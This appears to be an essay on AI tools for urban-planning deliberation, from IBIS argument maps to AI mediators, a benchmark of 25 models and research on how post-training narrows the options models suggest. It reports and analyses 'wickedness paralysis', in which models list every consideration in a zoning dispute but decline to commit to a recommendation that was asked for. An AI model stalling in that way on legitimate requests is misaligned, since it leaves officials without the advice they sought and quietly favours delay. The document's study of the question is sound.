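Werner Kunz and Rittel had already designed a tool for this kind of planning. Their working paper *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) describes the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, which records a dispute as it develops. An issue is a question that people disagree about, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Any of these can raise a new issue.

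Suppose a developer wants to put 40 affordable flats on a street where the zoning rules allow only houses. The developer asks the city for a variance, which is permission to depart from the rules. A small part of the map might look like this:

- Issue: Should the city grant the variance?
  - Position 1: Yes.
    - For: Forty households in temporary housing would get homes.
    - Against: The building would shade the gardens behind it all winter.
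  - Position 2: No.
    - For: People bought their houses expecting the rule to stay.
    - Against: The rule keeps poorer families out of an area with good schools.
- New issue: Should the city change the rule for the whole district?

The new issue comes from the argument about schools, because a rule that unfairly excludes families from one street probably does the same on the next. The map also separates claims that a surveyor can check, such as how much shade the building would cast, from value judgments that nobody can check. A speaker at a public meeting might mix the two. Both sides can now see that the decision depends on whether the owners' expectations should outweigh other families' access to the schools. Anyone who thinks the city is asking the wrong question can add an issue to the map.

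The map does not show how much weight each argument deserves, and counting the arguments would be silly, since one may matter more than all the others together. Maintaining the map also takes a lot of work, because a real dispute can produce hundreds of entries that somebody has to write, sort and link.

### AI as mapper and mediator

Language models can do much of that work. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes a system that turns transcripts of public discussions into structured arguments. Residents can also report a local problem and its location through a bot on the messaging service Telegram.

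*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a system with three AI agents. Participants write their opinions in ordinary prose. One agent asks questions about them, a second maps each participant's claims, and a third adds the claims to a shared map. In the paper's example, a student complains that collaborative documents are confusing, especially big spreadsheets, and the first agent asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the spreadsheet. A similar agent might ask a resident of the street with the proposed flats whether she objects to the height of the building or to the people who would live in it. Participants write all the arguments themselves and can ignore the questions. The system is only a design so far, and its effect on people's reasoning is untested.

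Bhatia and colleagues report that an earlier chat agent, built by Ito and others, tracked a discussion as an IBIS tree and sent prompts to the participants. The discussions became more comprehensive and the participants more satisfied. Nomura and others found that people who brainstormed with IBIS-based agents each produced more ideas, and hesitated less to contribute, than people who brainstormed only with each other. These gains are useful, but neither result shows that a group reached a better decision.

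A mediator goes further than a mapper by proposing wording the group might agree on. In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers studied an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how fair discussion can make political decisions legitimate. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question about British politics. One model drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the draft with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

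The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Views within groups also tended to converge. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that was representative of the British population.

A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary recruits rather than professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could unite around a false belief. A statement can also win support by being vague. Everyone on the street might endorse "The city should build affordable homes and respect the character of existing neighbourhoods", and the council would still not know whether to grant the variance. An issue map is better here because it keeps the disagreement visible.

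Later work continues in both directions. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) evaluates language models that adapt their strategy to help a group agree, while *OmouAI* (2026) adds simulated personas to deliberation about policy. Such personas might help an official anticipate objections. But simulated people have often been poor substitutes for real ones, so the official might miss common objections while preparing for some that no resident has.

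Organising an argument can overlap with giving advice. The reports from Anastasiou and De Liddo's system can include policy recommendations alongside the summaries and clustered arguments.

### The case for a recommendation

A council that cannot decide still affects the outcome. If it delays long enough, the developer will leave, the street will stay as it is and the forty households will keep waiting. An adviser who only lists considerations may therefore help whichever side benefits from delay without ever having to defend doing so.

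People can also criticise a recommendation more easily than a list of considerations. If an AI system advises the council to grant the variance because forty homes matter more than winter sunlight, a resident can dispute that premise. She can't do this with a list that mentions sunlight, housing, fairness and property rights without weighing them against each other. Rittel wanted people to make their deontic premises (claims about what ought to be) explicit, and a recommendation with reasons does this for at least some of them.

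An AI system cannot give an argument for every judgement behind its recommendation, for a reason that Rittel explained. A person who distrusts her first impression of a plan may judge its cost, upkeep and safety separately, then divide cost into land, construction and roofing. She eventually has to judge each part without further argument, so the more systematic she is, the more of these judgements she makes. If an AI system scored a plan for flats on three aspects, with three parts to each, its total would rest on nine unargued judgements and on the weights that combined them. The result would look more objective than a first impression, but it would contain more places where somebody's values could enter unnoticed.

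An AI system can avoid part of this difficulty by making its recommendation conditional. In the case of the two freeway routes, route A saves 10 minutes and displaces 200 households, and route B saves 6 minutes and displaces 50. The system could advise the city as follows:

| Households the city would accept losing per minute saved | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 8 | Build neither |
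| Between about 8 and 37.5 | Route B |
| More than 37.5 | Route A |

The lower threshold is the rate at which route B's benefit equals its cost (50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3). This advice is definite for nearly every rate, engineers can check the thresholds, and the council still has to choose the rate. The method is harder to apply to the street, where nobody has put numbers on sunlight or access to schools. Even so, the system could recommend granting the variance unless the council thinks the owners' expectations matter more than the new homes.

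Somebody has to answer for the decision, whatever form the AI's advice takes. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose that a named person should be answerable for each decision to which a model contributes. They also say officials should check the model's output against original sources, disclose how they used it and remain able to do the work without it. They recommend using models to collect, interpret and synthesise information and to draft documents, but do not include choosing between policies among these uses.

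The rule about a named person is sensible because a councillor, unlike a model, can lose her seat over the flats. But, as Levine fears, she may simply sign whatever the system recommends because it is quick and cheap. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey in which workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey doesn't show that confidence caused the difference, but it does support asking the councillor to give her own reasons when she signs.

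### How 25 models handled planning questions

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models on Urban Planning Bench, a set of 405 questions in an American and a Chinese version. The questions drew on professional examinations and university courses, and a panel of five planning academics and practitioners reviewed them. Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most of these were small. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all among their makers' cheaper models. Claude Haiku did best, with an average of about 84 per cent, and the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did worst, with 39 per cent.

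The questions fall into five levels, named after a well-known classification of thinking skills.

| Level | What the question asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct fact | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Use knowledge to solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Judge whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8% |
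| Evaluate | Supply the right term for something described | 37.9% |

A language model graded answers at the first three levels, and the plan was for the expert panel to assess the other two. Deng and colleagues compared the model's grading with the panel's on 60 questions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was the highest result from the nine versions of the grading instructions they tried, and the lowest was 0.38, so it probably makes the grader look slightly better than it is.

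Deng and colleagues conclude from the scores that models can recall facts and write plausible analysis but have a weak grasp of how planning concepts relate. The form of the questions may explain much of this apparent weakness. Someone who guesses whether a claim is true will be right half the time. Someone who judges each of four statements with 86 per cent accuracy will get all four right only about 55 per cent of the time (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55), so a question that requires a complete set of correct choices is harder even if the knowledge is the same. Deng and colleagues adjusted for how difficult experts thought the questions were, but this does not adjust for the form of the questions.

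The lowest score, for "Evaluate", also doesn't necessarily show that models are bad at judging plans. The example question for that category asks for the name of the theory that a city grows around several centres, the multiple nuclei model. Whether an AI can answer that question doesn't establish whether it would give good advice on the flats.

Deng and colleagues read the models' answers and describe a failure they call "wickedness paralysis", in which a model lists every consideration in a value conflict and then declines to commit to a recommendation. Their example is a zoning variance that sets neighbourhood preservation against affordable housing. The models typically mentioned community character, housing supply, fairness, property rights and precedent, and ended with remarks such as "the decision should balance all stakeholder interests". The observation is plausible, but Deng and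 colleagues do not report how many models did this or how often.

They use their findings to advise planners on what to delegate:

- AI systems can do literature reviews, generate scenarios and identify effects across different fields, with ordinary professional review.
- They can write first drafts on specific planning problems, which planners should then check against local rules and substantially revise.
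- They should not interpret regulations, settle conflicts of value or decide how to carry out a plan.

Some tasks in the third group are hard because models lack facts, and others because they require value judgments. The models' most frequent failure in the study was inventing regulations, often by mixing rules from different places. An official can look up whether a rule exists, and a model with access to the right documents might stop making this mistake. Knowledge of particular places also varied with a model's origin. American models scored 13.6 points higher on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, while Chinese models did about equally well on both. More data could reduce that gap, but data on zoning can't determine how much the owners' expectations should count.

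### Unable to commit, or trained not to

Deng and colleagues explain the paralysis in two ways. In one passage they say that models avoid taking positions because they were trained to give balanced, uncontroversial answers. In another they attribute the models' limits to lasting features of planning, such as conflicting values and democratic accountability. Developers could change the behaviour fairly easily if it comes from training, but a better model would be no more help if the cause is planning itself.

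Other evidence favours the first, at least for the refusal itself. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models to describe the best solution to the climate crisis in one sentence. A typical answer called a rapid move to renewable energy, together with carbon capture, "the most effective way" to deal with the crisis. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments also argued for one side of a British policy when researchers told them to. Models can therefore take a side on a disputed question if the request calls for it.

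That does not show they do it well. A better test would ask models for a recommendation in the variance case, then change one fact. For example, if the city turned out to own an empty site two streets away, a sensible adviser would reconsider, and if it kept the same advice, it would have to explain why. Deng and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Developers have also published rules that encourage reticence. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, says they should help users make their own best decisions. OpenAI says this includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also commits never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. It says it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what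 is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

OpenAI says that most of its guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists rules from one version and marks "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, along with one about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. An official who wants a recommendation on the flats can therefore probably get one by asking plainly.

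But OpenAI's rules can't explain most of what Deng and colleagues saw, because only one of their 25 models came from OpenAI and twelve came from Alibaba. The rules do show that at least one large developer wants its models to be reticent by default, and developers can train a model to follow such a preference. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, directly in training, including to rank responses. A trained habit is therefore the most likely explanation of the paralysis, but nobody has yet shown this for the models in the study.

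There is a good case for an AI helping people argue about a policy instead of recommending one. A model that many councils use can spread its preferences as easily as its mistakes, and no voter has chosen those preferences. The case is weaker when an official has asked for a recommendation, can see the reasons for it and has to defend the decision herself.

Objectivity is also harder to define than the rules suggest. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press report, says that OpenAI's paper on political bias never defines bias. OpenAI instead tests for behaviours such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering a disputed topic from one side. An answer about the flats could avoid all of these and still slant the decision, for example by giving equal space to the shade in the gardens and the need for homes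 but leaving out the schools.

### Who chooses the options

An AI system that only maps the argument can steer it in the same way. If its map shows only the positions for and against the flats, the council may never consider building them on the empty site two streets away. Residents are unlikely to argue for an option that nobody has mentioned.

Peter and colleagues measured how training changes the options that models mention. In eight families of open models, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have been trained further to work as chatbots. They also tested four cheaper commercial models and ClimateGPT, a model trained for questions about the climate. They worded the question about the best climate solution in 64 ways and put each wording to each model 50 times, which produced 92,800 answers. Another AI model picked out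 the solutions in these answers, and the researchers grouped them into 48 topics. A manual check found that 89 per cent of the groupings were correct.

To measure variety, they converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between pairs. Base models produced the most varied solutions. Post-training reduced the variety, and large post-trained models produced less varied solutions than small ones.

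The researchers also estimated how the odds of mentioning each topic changed, and they report that renewable energy became "almost 50 times" more likely to appear. That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Suppose a base model mentions renewable energy in 10 per cent of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45, roughly the estimate for large post-trained models, gives 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent, so the topic would appear about eight times as often. The estimate compares large post-trained models with smaller base models, so it reflects size as well as training.

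Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less likely to appear, although the newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the older open ones did. An official who has learned which options one model tends to leave out may therefore be wrong about what another model omits.

Narrower answers are not always worse. The models had to answer in one sentence and usually to give the best or most promising solution, so good advisers might well give similar answers. Peter and colleagues accept that variety is not valuable for its own sake and that post-training also removes harmful and irrelevant material. A base model's answers are a poor guide to which solutions deserve attention, because they only show what the model tends to write. The study shows that training changes which options people are likely to see, but it does not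 show that the missing options are better.

The researchers compare the result with a known tendency in climate debates to favour technical fixes over political change. A second test, on poverty and homelessness, fits that pattern less well. The odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold and those of mentioning retraining about 11-fold, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell to about a twentieth of their earlier level. A basic income would be a large political change, so post-training does not simply remove radical ideas. But city officials who asked such a model about homelessness would read a lot about income and skills and very little about landlords. In Rittel and Webber's terms, the answer would already assume one explanation of the problem before anyone had discussed it.

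This makes Rittel's division of labour look less safe than it did in 1971. He thought a computer might help produce options because that was the easy part, and he left the judgement to people. But if a model produces only a narrow set of options, it has already excluded some before people begin to judge.

Peter and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the commercial models to brainstorm a wide range of solutions before answering reduced the most extreme results, but alternative economic systems still rarely appeared. ClimateGPT stayed closer to the base models, though it also favoured some topics over others. Residents and officials could take a simpler precaution, which the researchers did not test, and write down their own options before seeing the AI system's. They can then use the system to find what they missed, and it has less influence on what they consider.

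Using an AI system to sort what people have written requires the same care. The third agent in Bhatia and colleagues' design merges claims that are nearly the same. It might merge "People will lose their homes" with "The neighbourhood will disappear", even though compensation could address only the first. The design links each merged entry to the original posts, so a resident who finds her objection listed under somebody else's can ask for it to be listed separately before the council votes.
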